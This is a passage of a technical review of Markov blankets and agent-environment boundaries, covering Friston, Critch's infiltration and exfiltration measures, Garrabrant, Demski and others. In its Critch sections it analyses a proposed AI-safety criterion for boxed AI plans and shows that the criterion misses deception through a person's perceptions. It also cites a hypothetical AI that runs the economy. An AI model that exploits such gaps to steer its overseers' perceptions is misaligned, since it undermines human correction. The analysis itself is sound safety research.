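Every bipartition has a causal blanket, including those with no agent on either side. The barometer and the rain have one, and so do two dice in separate rooms, though the dice's S and A are constants. The earlier paper *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) makes a similar point about models, that one can always add a sensor process and an action process to two interacting processes. Doing so makes the interactions explicit without changing the dynamics.

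Since existence excludes nothing, Rosas and colleagues suggest using the synchronous remainder to rank candidate bipartitions. A large remainder is a good reason to doubt a candidate, but a small one is much weaker evidence for it. The two dice, for example, have a remainder of zero because they do not interact, so we would at least have to require some transfer in both directions. The remainder also stays the same when we exchange X and Y, so we cannot use it to tell whether the controller or the room is the agent.

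The ranking may also end in a tie. In the heated room, the four variables are updated together from their previous values with independent noise, and we can divide them into two groups in seven ways. The remainder is zero, the best possible score, for all seven, because the next values of any two variables are independent given the present state of all four. Even the division into {E, M} and {S, A} gets this score, although every variable then belongs to the interface.

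We could prefer divisions that leave something internal and something external, but two of the seven do. Grouping the controller's memory with the heater gives the usual labels. Grouping it with the thermometer makes the room temperature sensory and the memory active, with the thermometer inside and the heater outside. The remainder gives no reason to prefer either division.

The search becomes hard in larger systems. Twenty variables allow 524,287 bipartitions, and each one needs its own groups and its own estimate of the remainder, so in practice someone has to propose the bipartition. The paper assumes a reliable statistical model and contains proofs but no test on data.

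### Particles in a brain scan

Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020), in *Parcels and particles*, also tried to find the boundaries. They used brain scans that measured blood flow every 3.22 seconds while one person watched moving dots, stationary dots or a fixation point, without having to respond. They summarised the activity of small patches of brain, about 4 mm in radius, as 1,024 variables.

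They then estimated the influence of each variable on the others with a linear model that allowed for the slow response of blood flow and included the stimuli. The model excluded influences between variables more than 32 mm apart. They used a statistical comparison to remove nearly 60% of the remaining connections, which did not improve the model enough to justify the complexity they added.

The partition itself works as follows:

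1. Choose the variable with the strongest connections to the rest and call it internal.
2. Find its blanket with Pearl's rule.
3. Call the internal variable and its blanket a "particle", and repeat with the variables that remain.
4. Discard the internal variables, summarise each particle's blanket by its slowest patterns of activity, and treat those patterns as the variables of the next, coarser scale.

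Applying these steps again and again reduced the brain to 57 particles, then to five, and finally to one. Friston and colleagues do separate sensory from active states, using the same missing influences as the four equations. They give counts for individual particles:

| Scale | Particles | Example | Internal | Active | Sensory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 57 | Visual cortex | 1 | 29 | 44 |
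| Third | 5 | Upper part of the cortex | 6 | 71 | 87 |
| Fourth | 1 | Whole brain | 8 | 0 | 24 |

However, these labels may have little to do with the direction of influence. Connections between brain regions nearly always run both ways, so when Friston and colleagues removed a connection, they removed it in both directions. All the connections that remain at the finest scale are therefore mutual. Under Pearl's rule, the blanket then includes every variable linked to the internal one and every variable linked to one of those.

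In the first particle, which is the visual cortex in the table, variables one link from the internal variable are active because they can have no links beyond the blanket. Variables two links away are sensory because they have no link to the internal variable. This is the chain E–S–A–M from the discussion of equilibrium. Later particles follow this pattern less closely, because earlier ones already include some of their neighbours.

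At the coarsest scale, the brain has 24 sensory states and no active ones. This is consistent with treating active states as actions, because this particle contains all the recorded variables, so the data include nothing outside it that an action could affect.

The steady-state blanket in this study is also only approximate. Friston and colleagues justify it by considering systems in which every variable returns quickly to its average. In their three-variable example, doubling the rate of return roughly halves the partial correlation between the blanket and each side, and quarters the partial correlation between the inside and the outside. The approximation therefore improves as dependencies weaken throughout the system, and it becomes exact only in the limit where no variable depends on any other.

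Friston and colleagues also admit that the partition is far from unique. Starting from a different variable, or changing the number of internal variables per particle, would produce different particles. They originally intended to develop a practical tool for dividing up brain scans, but gave this up because the theory and the question of uniqueness proved too involved. They leave open whether a best partition exists. Their main result, that activity became slower from each scale to the next, does not depend on the sensory and active labels.

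### Labels that move

Friston's candle flame has no blanket because its molecules keep changing. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead avoid this problem by labelling every observed element as environment, boundary or internal, and letting the labels change over time. An element can move from the environment to the inside only through the boundary.

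The model describes the whole system with three hidden variables, one for each label, and each variable can have several dimensions. An element's current label determines which hidden variable its measurements reflect. The hidden variables change according to a linear model in which the environment and the inside do not influence each other directly. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels, the hidden variables and the model's parameters. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the highest score. The score rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

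They need some such penalty because blankets are so common. Even one element at one moment has a blanket, and letting boundaries move creates many more. Beck and Ramstead therefore look for the labels that give the simplest description of the system as a whole. Three of their four tests gave these results:

| System | Internal | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | Swinging balls | Balls during a collision | Balls at rest |
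| Newton's cradle, next most common | Swinging balls on one side | Balls at rest | Swinging balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | Zone that releases heat | Front and back edges of that zone | Burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz system | Motion around one loop | Passage between the loops | Motion around the other loop |

The fourth test was a simulation in which particles assemble into something like a cell. The model allowed up to 11 objects and used five. These included separate objects for a simple membrane and the more complex one it turned into, so the algorithm picked out stages of development as well as parts.

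The fuse result is the most impressive because the label moves with the flame through stationary material, which a method that fixes labels to the material could not do. But the algorithm sometimes reached other, lower-scoring solutions, such as treating the burnt part of the fuse as the object. Newton's cradle has two sensible solutions, which assign different balls to the boundary. For the Lorenz system, Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that "object" and "environment" are interchangeable. They judge the labels largely by whether they match human intuition, which is reasonable for a first demonstration but leaves harder cases without an independent standard.

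The algorithm does not separate sensory from active variables. Beck and Ramstead mention that one could divide a boundary into observations and actions, and that the boundary's statistics would then give the agent's policy and the environment's response. But their model has a single boundary variable that both sides can influence, which makes it a mixed variable.

This also undermines their claim that the inside and the outside are independent given the boundary's history. They argue that a known boundary history acts like a fixed driving force on two separate systems. They overlook that knowing the history of mixed variables makes the two sides dependent. Dividing the boundary into S and A and ruling out the four forbidden arrows would restore the independence.

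Beck and Ramstead also warn that their fitted models are unreliable for prediction. A linear model treats every nonlinear effect as noise, and without new observations the probabilities of the labels soon move towards being equal. This is a difficulty for an approach that justifies its labels by their usefulness for prediction. They plan to address both problems with models that switch between several linear regimes.

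## Critch's directed Markov blanket

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm finds a boundary but does not divide it. Andrew Critch considers the division essential because he wants to distinguish influences that respect a boundary from those that break through it. In 2022 he defined two quantities, infiltration and exfiltration, which measure in bits how much information crosses between the inside and the outside by forbidden routes. Agents with memory pass Critch's test, though they often fail the test for a steady-state blanket. But neither quantity detects deception through an agent's senses, which matters because other AI safety researchers want to use these quantities to define harm.

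### A world in four parts

Critch published the definition on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. He wants it to cover cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else. The boundary has an active part, which carries influence outward, and a passive part, which carries it inward. Together, the boundary and the interior make decisions that maintain this structure.

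Critch models the world as a Markov chain with discrete time steps. The state at each step is a complete description of the world, which he splits into the "viscera" V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. This report uses M for V and S for P. Every state of the world must correspond to exactly one combination of M, A, S and E, and every combination must correspond to a state of the world.

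Critch describes the active boundary as the features that the viscera "primarily" control, and the passive boundary as those that the environment primarily controls. These definitions are looser than Friston's, because a feature can be active even if the environment somewhat affects it. Critch expects every real boundary to leak, so he measures how much it leaks.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

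For a single time step, the two quantities are

- infiltration = I(Mₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Mₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ)
- exfiltration = I(Sₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Mₜ | Aₜ, Sₜ, Eₜ)

Infiltration is the information that the environment provides about the next state of the inner half, given the present M, A and S. Exfiltration is the information that M provides about the next state of the outer half, given the present environment, A and S. Critch then combines the values for all time steps, for instance by taking the average or maximum.

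An arrow from E to M or from E to A can cause infiltration, and an arrow from M to S or from M to E can cause exfiltration. Friston's equations forbid these four arrows and permit the other eight, which cause neither infiltration nor exfiltration.

For example, suppose that the next M copies a fair bit of E, with some rate of error, and ignore M's other inputs. The present M, A and S give no clue to the bit. Without knowing E, we are then completely uncertain about the next M, which amounts to 1 bit. Knowing E reduces the uncertainty to h(q), where q is the error rate, so infiltration is 1 − h(q):

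| Error rate of the copy | Infiltration (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 |

A copy that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss. At an error rate of 0.11, nearly nine copies in ten are right, but infiltration is only half a bit.

Infiltration also depends on what S reveals. If S shows the same bit without error, infiltration is zero no matter how accurate the direct copy is, because the copy adds nothing. If S shows the bit with a 20% chance of error, infiltration from a perfect direct copy is h(0.2), or about 0.72 bits. Low infiltration can therefore mean that the leak is weak or that it duplicates information already in S.

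Memory causes no infiltration. The earlier agent that stores its last reading of a fixed bit had no steady-state blanket, but its infiltration is zero. Its next M is a copy of the present S, so once S is known, the environment adds no information about the next M. Because Critch conditions on the present M, he counts only information that enters by a forbidden route during the current step, not what the agent already knows.

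A positive value always reflects real influence if the four variables describe the whole world. The barometer in the previous section seemed to affect the rain because nobody had recorded the air pressure. In Critch's model, the pressure must belong to one of the four parts, so it cannot be a hidden common cause. But nobody has a complete description of the world, and in an estimate from partial data, a hidden common cause can still produce a positive value.

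The length of a time step can determine whether infiltration is zero, although Critch says it is probably not crucial. Let E be a fresh coin toss at every tick of a clock. S copies E one tick later, and M copies S one tick after that. If we sample every tick, infiltration is zero. If we sample only every second tick, the present E determines the next M, but S holds that bit only at the skipped tick. Infiltration is then 1 bit per step, even though the information entered through the senses. The steps therefore have to be short enough to record each influence as it passes through the boundary.

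Critch's two formulas do not guarantee a path blanket unless we also require the synchronous remainder to be zero. In the earlier example where both sides display the same fresh coin toss, infiltration and exfiltration are zero even though M and E always match. Critch's causal diagram seems to exclude such a shared disturbance, because its arrows run only from one time step to the next, but the formulas allow it.

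### Decision rules and situation rules

Critch uses infiltration to say when a system can be described as making its own decisions. A decision rule r gives the probabilities of the next M and A for each present M, A and S, without using E. A situation rule gives the probabilities of the next S and E for each present A, S and E, without using M.

The true probabilities of the next M and A may depend on all four variables. Critch therefore introduces a description error, which measures how badly a decision rule predicts what the system does. One of his suggestions is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D, which is the extra surprise from predicting with r instead of the true probabilities. With a prime for the next value, this error splits into two parts:

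average D( p(M′, A′ | M, A, S, E) ‖ r ) = infiltration + average D( p(M′, A′ | M, A, S) ‖ r )

The second term is zero for the best possible rule, which uses the true probabilities given M, A and S, so infiltration is the smallest error that any decision rule can achieve. As Critch notes, a perfect rule requires zero infiltration, since no rule without access to E can account for E's direct effects.

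In the copying example with an error rate of 0.11, the best decision rule predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability and has a description error of 0.50 bits. A rule that gives 1 a probability of 0.8 has an error of about 0.82 bits, because it adds 0.32 bits to the unavoidable 0.50.

The description error does not depend on how sensible the decisions are, so a rule that exactly describes a reckless gambler has an error of zero. Critch allows the rule to be anything from a neural network to a procedure that settles for the first acceptable option.

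He then requires the rule to keep fitting over a stretch of time. The boundary must stay fairly intact throughout, and the system's decisions must not make the rule less accurate later. For example, a cell that digests its own membrane soon stops following the rule that described it as a cell. Applied to the situation rule, the same requirement means that the environment must remain hospitable, which Critch treats as a definition of the system's niche. Self-preservation is therefore part of his definition of a living system.

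### Perception and bypass

Measuring leaks without dividing the boundary would miss some of them. If B is the whole boundary, I(M′; E | M, B) is positive when the outside reaches the interior without passing through B. This would detect a probe in the brain, but not someone who seizes a person's arm and makes it sign a contract. The arm and the eye both belong to B, so moving the arm would count as an influence on the boundary, like light entering the eye.

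The division separates these cases. Light affects S, which is permitted, while seizing the arm is a direct influence of E on A, which is infiltration. In the heated room, warming the thermometer with a match acts through S, while turning the heater's valve by hand bypasses the controller. Direction therefore matters for more than naming, because whether an outside influence is permitted depends on which part of the boundary it reaches.

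### Boundary violations

The researcher davidad has proposed using boundaries in a safety plan called the Open Agency Architecture. Under this architecture, a powerful AI would stay in a box and produce only plans for limited tasks, and people would carry out a plan only after verifying that it meets formal safety criteria. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects his statements about boundaries, including the criterion that a plan must not violate the natural boundaries of humans. It also cites an explanation of his proposal that describes most of the criteria as violations of Markov blankets. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* explicitly links the idea to Critch's formula by proposing infiltration as the measure of how far something has pierced an agent's "membrane".

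This approach is attractive because nobody has to specify human values in full. Critch argues that people can often agree on where a boundary is by observing the flow of information, whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour. He also conjectures, plausibly, that groups of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries.

Deception is a hard test of the proposal. Suppose the heated room is cold and someone holds a match under the thermometer. The controller turns the heating off and the room gets colder. The false reading enters through S, so once we know S, knowing about the match doesn't help us predict what the controller will do next. Infiltration is therefore zero, and the decision rule still describes the controller exactly. Because the formula takes S as given, it treats a reading caused by a match the same as one caused by warm air. A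 forged letter that persuades someone to give away her savings also counts as zero infiltration, for the same reason.

Critch's informal account is stricter. In a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he says that a person's ability to decide whether to correct an AI has a boundary, which the AI should not violate by "messing with the human's perceptions, actions, or viscera". Infiltration covers direct interference with actions and viscera, but not with perceptions. The self-preservation requirement covers interference with perceptions only in extreme cases. If a lie persuades someone to drink poison, her decision rule soon stops fitting her behavior, but most lies don't kill the person deceived or make her less predictable.

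The amount of infiltration also need not match the amount of harm. Suppose that stray light flips an unused bit in the controller's memory at random, half of the time. This harmless leak can cause 1 bit of infiltration per step. Now suppose that each time step is one day and that, on one day in a thousand, a stone comes through the window without warning and smashes the controller. The stone causes only h(0.001), or about 0.011 bits, of infiltration. If the stone were certain to come, infiltration would be zero, because there would be no uncertainty for the environment to resolve. Taking the maximum over time does not solve this, since mutual information is already an average over everything that might happen at each step.

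Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey opens up in accordance with its own decision rule, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. The distinction is sensible, but the formula does not capture it. Bailey's rule can describe the opening of the membrane but not which DNA comes in, because that depends on Alex, who is part of Bailey's environment. The new DNA therefore raises both infiltration and the smallest possible description error, whether or not Bailey opened up. We could treat the open pore as part of S, but then an injection through a forced opening might also count as perception.

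Other difficulties concern what a boundary is supposed to protect. According to the explanation of davidad's plan, preserving boundaries would probably not prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside the blanket, though it might prevent deaths from violence and pandemics. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* points out that surgeons rightly cut into their patients. The same commenter imagines an AI that runs the entire economy until people can no longer support themselves, then stops. The compiler replied that the patient has consented and that stopping could break a promise. Those replies may well be right, but the formula measures the flow of information, which does not include consent or promises.

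### How Critch differs from Friston

Critch found Friston's writings "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action. He therefore built his definition from Pearl's causal diagrams, and learned only after his second draft that a 2022 book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston contained an almost identical division. The resemblance encouraged him, but he rejects the assumption that a living system minimises free energy. He gives three reasons:

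- Many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of optimising.
- Organisms can bargain with each other to save energy, which they can then spend on other goals.
- Organisms probably exist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers, and not because they minimise the surprise of their world models.

The point about bargaining seems to depend on free energy being a kind of fuel. In Friston's theory it is a statistical quantity, so an organism can minimise it while using plenty of fuel. The other two points are real disagreements. Critch's definition doesn't require anything to be at a minimum, and it allows any decision rule that fits and continues to fit.

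Critch's measures also do not need a steady state. Friston's 2013 argument assumed a system that had settled into a lasting pattern, whereas infiltration can be calculated for a single step of a growing or dying organism. In this respect Critch is closer to the later work on path blankets and to Lewandowski and colleagues. If their embedded agent's current internal state and input are enough to compute its next internal state, the environment adds no further information, so infiltration into M is zero.

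### Features that both sides control

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, called Critch's post his favourite reading on LessWrong in the past year. He already knew he was wrong to treat boundaries as symmetric, and the post showed him how much the mistake mattered. But he doubted that every boundary splits neatly into an active and a passive part.

He suggested instead defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the perceptive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Together they cover the boundary, but they can overlap, so a mixed variable, such as the wall between two rooms, would belong to both. He also suggested that the active part could be where the agent thinks of its interventions as taking place, and the perceptive part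 where it thinks of its perceptions as taking place. Some of the boundary might then belong to neither.

Critch replied that we could use the Shapley value to assign each feature to whichever side controls it more. This rule from game theory divides credit among contributors by averaging how much each one adds across every order in which they could join. Except for ties, this would always divide the features without overlap.

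The two sides can tie for control of a boundary feature even in simple cases. Suppose M and E are independent fair coin tosses at each step, and the feature's next value records whether they match. If we measure control by how many bits about the feature each side supplies, the side added first supplies 0 bits and the side added second supplies 1 bit. Averaging over both orders gives each side a credit of ½ bit. If we break the tie by calling the feature sensory, M influences S and exfiltration is 1 bit. If we call it active, E influences A and infiltration is 1 bit. A convention can settle the label, but either choice leaves a leak of 1 bit.

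Garrabrant accepted that the Shapley value would produce a division but found it "a little too approximate". He expected some parts of a boundary to seem controlled by both sides or by neither.

### Boundaries and frames

Scott Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) distinguishes two ways of separating an agent from its environment. A boundary divides the world's objects into those inside the agent and those outside it. A frame factors the set of possible world states into a state of the agent and a state of the environment. Every boundary gives a frame, because we can list the states of the objects on each side.

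Not every frame corresponds to a boundary. Suppose the world consists of two coins, X and Y. We can describe its state by how each coin has landed, or by how X has landed and whether the two match. Both descriptions are complete, and in both the two parts can vary freely. But "whether the two match" is not an object, so only the first description corresponds to a boundary between the coins. Garrabrant wants frames because they can also describe genes, memes and algorithms, which are not particular collections of atoms.

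The choice of frame can affect Critch's measures. Suppose X is a fair coin tossed afresh at every step, and Y copies the previous value of X. If X is the inside and Y the outside, exfiltration is 1 bit per step. If the outside is instead described by whether the two coins match, exfiltration falls to zero. The next match depends on both the old X and the new X, and because the new X is a fresh toss, knowing the old X does not help predict the match. The bit moves to the synchronous remainder, because the new X and the new match are dependent given the old X. This is another reason to add the remainder to Critch's two measures.

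Garrabrant also describes "thick" boundaries, which belong to both the inside and the outside. Given the state of the thick boundary, any compatible state of the inside can occur with any compatible state of the outside. This is like conditional independence, but it concerns possibility rather than probability. He suggests that the history of an agent's development might have to count as part of its boundary, or the boundary may not separate the agent from its surroundings. The path blanket includes history for a similar reason.

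In the same post, Garrabrant connects the two directions of flow with two things that people value. Keeping information inside protects privacy, and keeping the outside from controlling the inside protects free will. Exfiltration roughly measures threats to privacy, and infiltration roughly measures threats to free will. Garrabrant wrote the post before the active and passive parts became central to Critch's definition, and he warned that he had paid too little attention to direction in it. Critch wanted to use "boundary" for factored states as well, so that the term could cover social boundaries, and Garrabrant agreed.

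### Following a moving agent

Moving animals seem to be a problem for any boundary made of fixed variables. Abram Demski presented this objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023). Suppose each variable describes one small region of space at one moment, and a beetle will run left or right depending on where a shadow falls. A blanket drawn around both paths includes empty air, while a blanket drawn around only one misses the beetle when it runs the other way.

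Waiting to see which way the beetle goes does not help, because a Markov blanket describes dependencies among variables whose values we do not yet know. Once we know all the values, learning one again changes nothing, so all the variables are trivially independent and any set of them is a blanket. We could instead give the beetle its own variable at each moment, wherever it is, but the objection is that we would then have already found the agent and would not need a blanket to find it.

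John Wentworth, another researcher who posts on LessWrong, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. Any random variable can be a blanket if the two sides are independent given its value, even if it is not a set of nodes in the original diagram. Such a variable can depend on the whole state of the world. One example is "the temperature of the beetle's shell", since it has a value wherever the beetle goes. Demski then marked the post as no longer endorsed and later explained that the argument had wrongly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into an underlying causal model.

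Wentworth nevertheless thought the objection had revealed a gap, because the simplest version of the theory leaves out the agent's location. Demski disagreed, arguing that one can know that shell temperature and similar variables form a blanket without knowing where the shell is. He was more concerned that these derived variables might lose their causal properties. Demski aimed his post mainly at Critch, who needs a direction of influence to tell inputs from outputs. A random variable with no place in a causal diagram has no arrows to show that direction.

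Critch's definition partly answers this concern. His M, A, S and E are functions of the world's state and need not correspond to separate regions of space, so they can follow the beetle. Direction comes from the order of time steps and the world's transition probabilities. Because every combination of the four values is a possible state of the world, we can keep M, A and S fixed, change E, and ask what would happen next. Infiltration therefore still has a causal meaning even though the variables are derived.

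That answer depends on the lossless split, however, and Garrabrant singled out the split of the boundary into A and S as especially unrealistic. Not every state of a beetle can occur with every state of its surroundings. For example, the beetle and a stone cannot occupy the same place. We can sometimes avoid such conflicts by describing the surroundings relative to the beetle, but then the beetle's movements change the description of everything around it. If M rather than A determines how the beetle moves during the next step, that change counts as exfiltration.

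Growth and decay are harder to accommodate than movement. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that living systems continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so organisms do not have stable Markov blankets. Derived variables can represent a boundary whose material is replaced, such as a membrane that keeps its function while its molecules change. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm tracks such a boundary in the burning fuse. But Critch uses the same four sets of possible states at every time step. S and A would therefore need values even for an embryo that has not yet formed a skin or a corpse that is losing one, and his definition does not specify them.

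## Which choices change the labels

Critch lets the modeller decide which features of the world S and A describe. Any modeller also has to choose which side is the inside, where its edge lies, how often to record the system and which variables to record. Exchanging the two sides only renames the variables, so the four equations still hold once we adjust the labels. The same is usually true of moving the edge. But a longer time step or a different set of variables can make the equations fail for the same physical system, turning clean sensory and active states into mixed ones. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that such labels belong to a model and not to the world.

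### Exchanging the two sides

If we treat the room as the inside, the thermometer and the heater swap labels. The labels can be swapped this way in every system that obeys the four equations. Exchanging E with M and S with A turns the forbidden arrow from E to M into one from M to E, and the forbidden arrow from E to A into one from M to S. Both resulting arrows were already forbidden, so the list of forbidden arrows stays the same.

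Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe the same symmetry in terms of information. They define an agent as a function that takes the history of observations and actions and gives the probability of each next action. An environment is the same kind of function, except that it gives probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the two sets of symbols therefore turns every agent into an environment. They then measure two capacities:

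- An agent's plasticity is the directed information from its observations to its actions.
- An agent's empowerment is the directed information from its actions to its observations.

For a particular agent and environment, plasticity and empowerment are the inward and outward flows described in the discussion of POMDPs. To measure potential influence, Abel and colleagues take the largest plasticity over a set of possible environments, or the largest empowerment over a set of possible agents. They also extend directed information to any two stretches of a record, such as one week's observations and the next week's actions.

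"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the other way round. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob play poker, so each is the other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, which raises both her empowerment and Bob's potential plasticity. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is a useful reminder that empowerment depends on the environment as well as the agent, so even the most capable agent has none if its environment doesn't respond to its actions.

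Abel and colleagues also speculate that a system is an agent exactly when its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. But their result implies that the environment's are then above zero too, so the room would count as an agent under this condition whenever the controller does.

The two flows limit each other because they add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, which is at most one bit per step when there are two possible actions and two possible observations. Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, a coin toss decides whether the light is on, so the mouse can only react. The lever's control over the light increases gradually along the row until it is complete at the other end. If we swap the roles of mouse and environment, the row runs from an environment with high empowerment to one with high plasticity.

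Either measure can be zero even when the influence exists. In a deterministic environment, an agent's past actions already determine everything it has observed, so its observations add no information about its next action. Its plasticity is therefore zero, however strongly it reacts to them. Similarly, the perfectly reliable controller in the discussion of causal blankets seemed to have no actions.

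Exchanging the sides is harmless only if the blanket stays the same. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that in a Bayesian network we have to choose the internal node before there is a blanket to divide. They count the internal node's parents as sensory and its children as active. In their alarm network, choosing "movement" as the internal node makes the alarm active. Choosing the alarm instead makes movement sensory and adds the neighbours' phone calls to the blanket, so changing the internal node changes which nodes are in the blanket as well as their labels.

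### Moving the edge

When someone reaches for a cup, light from the scene stimulates her retina, which drives the optic nerve. The signal continues to the brain, the motor neurons and the muscles, which change the scene. If we treat each link as one-way, we can put the sensory edge at the retina or the optic nerve, and the active edge at the muscles or the motor neurons:

| Sensory | Active | External | Internal |
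|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Muscles | Scene | Optic nerve, brain, motor neurons |
| Retina | Motor neurons | Scene, muscles | Optic nerve, brain |
| Optic nerve | Muscles | Scene, retina | Brain, motor neurons |
| Optic nerve | Motor neurons | Scene, retina, muscles | Brain |

All four rows satisfy the four equations, and each has its own path blanket if the noise is independent. Moving the edge inward makes the retina an external state instead of a sensory one, but it creates no forbidden arrow.

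The label does change if the links at the new edge run both ways. Suppose the motor neurons are internal and "muscles" stands for the muscles' length. This is a mixed variable, because the motor neurons and the weight of the cup both influence it directly. If "muscles" instead stands for how strongly the motor neurons have activated them, the variable is not mixed, because the cup's weight does not directly influence activation. Similarly, the radiator's heat output was mixed, but the position of its valve was not.

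In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on learning from rewards, Sutton and Barto (2018) give a well-known rule for choosing which edge to use. They place the boundary at "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". They therefore put the calculation of the reward outside the agent, even if the agent knows exactly how it works, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

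The rule favours the last row of the table, because nobody has absolute control over her retina, or over muscles that tire and meet resistance. But applied strictly, the rule pushes the boundary further inward. A doctor's hammer can make motor neurons fire without any command from the brain, and no noisy variable is under absolute control. We can avoid this by taking "control" to mean that the agent sets the probabilities of its actions, as a POMDP policy does. We must still identify an agent before applying the rule, however. Sutton and Barto add that the boundary can lie in different places for different purposes, and that one complicated robot may contain many agents.

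The choice can matter even if the machine behaves identically. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers preprocessing steps that we can assign to either the agent or the environment. Suppose a thermostat rounds its reading to "cold" or "warm" and then turns the heating fully on or off. If the rounding belongs to the agent, its observation is the exact temperature, and a better agent would heat less at 18 degrees than at 10. If the rounding belongs to the environment, the agent observes only one bit and may already be optimal. Whether the thermostat is optimal thus depends on where we draw the edge, although both descriptions satisfy the four equations.

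In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this to agency as a whole. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work, which require a system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each condition depends on a prior commitment, and they call the whole set of commitments a reference frame, which is different from Garrabrant's "frame". For the boundary, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. For the source of action, they draw on work by Zachary Kenton and others, who identify agents from causal diagrams and acknowledge that the answer depends on which variables the diagram contains.

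This seems right, but Abel and colleagues also call these commitments arbitrary, which is too strong a word for the choice of boundary. An eye surgeon has good reason to treat the retina as part of the patient, and someone who studies how the brain decodes signals has good reason to start at the optic nerve. Once either of them has drawn the boundary, experiments can show whether anything outside it directly influences the active states.

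Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. For example, a beginner at the piano mostly observes which notes come out, while a skilled player treats the notes as her actions. The arrows from the brain to the fingers to the keys are the same for both players, so the four equations alone would not show this difference.

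### Sampling a system less often

As in the room described once a minute, a long time step can add forbidden arrows. To see how strong they are, take a chain in which E influences S and S influences A. Each variable returns to its average at a rate of 1, and both arrows have a strength of 1:

- rate of change of E = −E + ω_E
- rate of change of S = −S + E + ω_S
- rate of change of A = −A + S + ω_A

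Now suppose we record the three variables only at intervals of Δ, and predict each next value from the three present values. Without the arrows, a deviation in E would shrink by a factor of e^(−Δ) between recordings. The effect of E on S builds up throughout the interval, so its coefficient is Δ e^(−Δ). To reach A, the effect has to arrive at S at some point within the interval and then pass on to A in the time that remains. Adding up over all possible moments of arrival gives a coefficient of

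(Δ²/2) e^(−Δ)

No arrow runs from E to A in the continuous system, but there is one in the recordings:

| Interval Δ | E → S (permitted) | E → A (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The forbidden arrow is Δ/2 times as strong as the permitted one, so it is negligible at short intervals and stronger beyond Δ = 2.

The problem is worse in the heated room, because its arrows form a loop. If we record the evenly balanced room at intervals of 1, all four forbidden arrows appear. The arrow from E to M has a strength of about 0.18, the one from M to E about −0.18, and those from E to A and from M to S about −0.06 each. Both the thermometer and the heater are then mixed variables, so the room has no active states left under the child rule.

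If we know that the system is linear and continuous, we can sometimes undo this by taking the matrix logarithm of the sampled coefficients and dividing it by Δ, which gives back the original drift. For the chain, this works at any interval. The heated room oscillates with a period of about 8.9, so the answer is unique only if we sample at least every 4.4 units of time. With slower sampling, faster oscillations would fit the same coefficients.

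In real data, noise in the estimates can hide the difference between a weak arrow and none. The scans in Friston's brain-scan study were seconds apart, while neurons exchange signals within milliseconds, so any direction of influence found depends heavily on the model of what happened between scans.

### Sums and differences

The choice of variables can change the verdict without any loss of information. Replace the heated room's S and A with their sum, B₁ = S + A, and their difference, B₂ = S − A. The equations become

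- rate of change of E = −E + ½B₁ − ½B₂ + ω_E
- rate of change of B₁ = −B₁ + E − M + ω₁
- rate of change of B₂ = −B₂ + E + M + ω₂
- rate of change of M = −M + ½B₁ + ½B₂ + ω_M

B₁ and B₂ determine S and A, and vice versa, so the new pair is as good a blanket as the old one. But E and M now each influence both new variables, which makes B₁ and B₂ mixed variables.

This example also qualifies the earlier argument against mixed variables, that knowing their history makes E and M dependent. The history of B₁ alone would make them dependent, because its changes reflect E − M, and so would the history of B₂ alone, because its changes reflect E + M. But the two dependencies have opposite signs and cancel exactly, so the pair is still a path blanket. If B₂ were noisier than B₁, the dependencies would not cancel. Converting back to S and A wouldn't restore the path blanket, because S and A would then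 share some of their noise, which also breaks it. A change of variables within the blanket can therefore hide the division, but it can't create a path blanket where there was none.

In the heated room, the four equations determine the original variables, up to scale, as well as their labels. E influences a weighted sum αS + βA unless α is zero, and M influences it unless β is zero, so the only unmixed sums are S and A and their multiples. With more variables in the blanket, several choices of variables may be unmixed.

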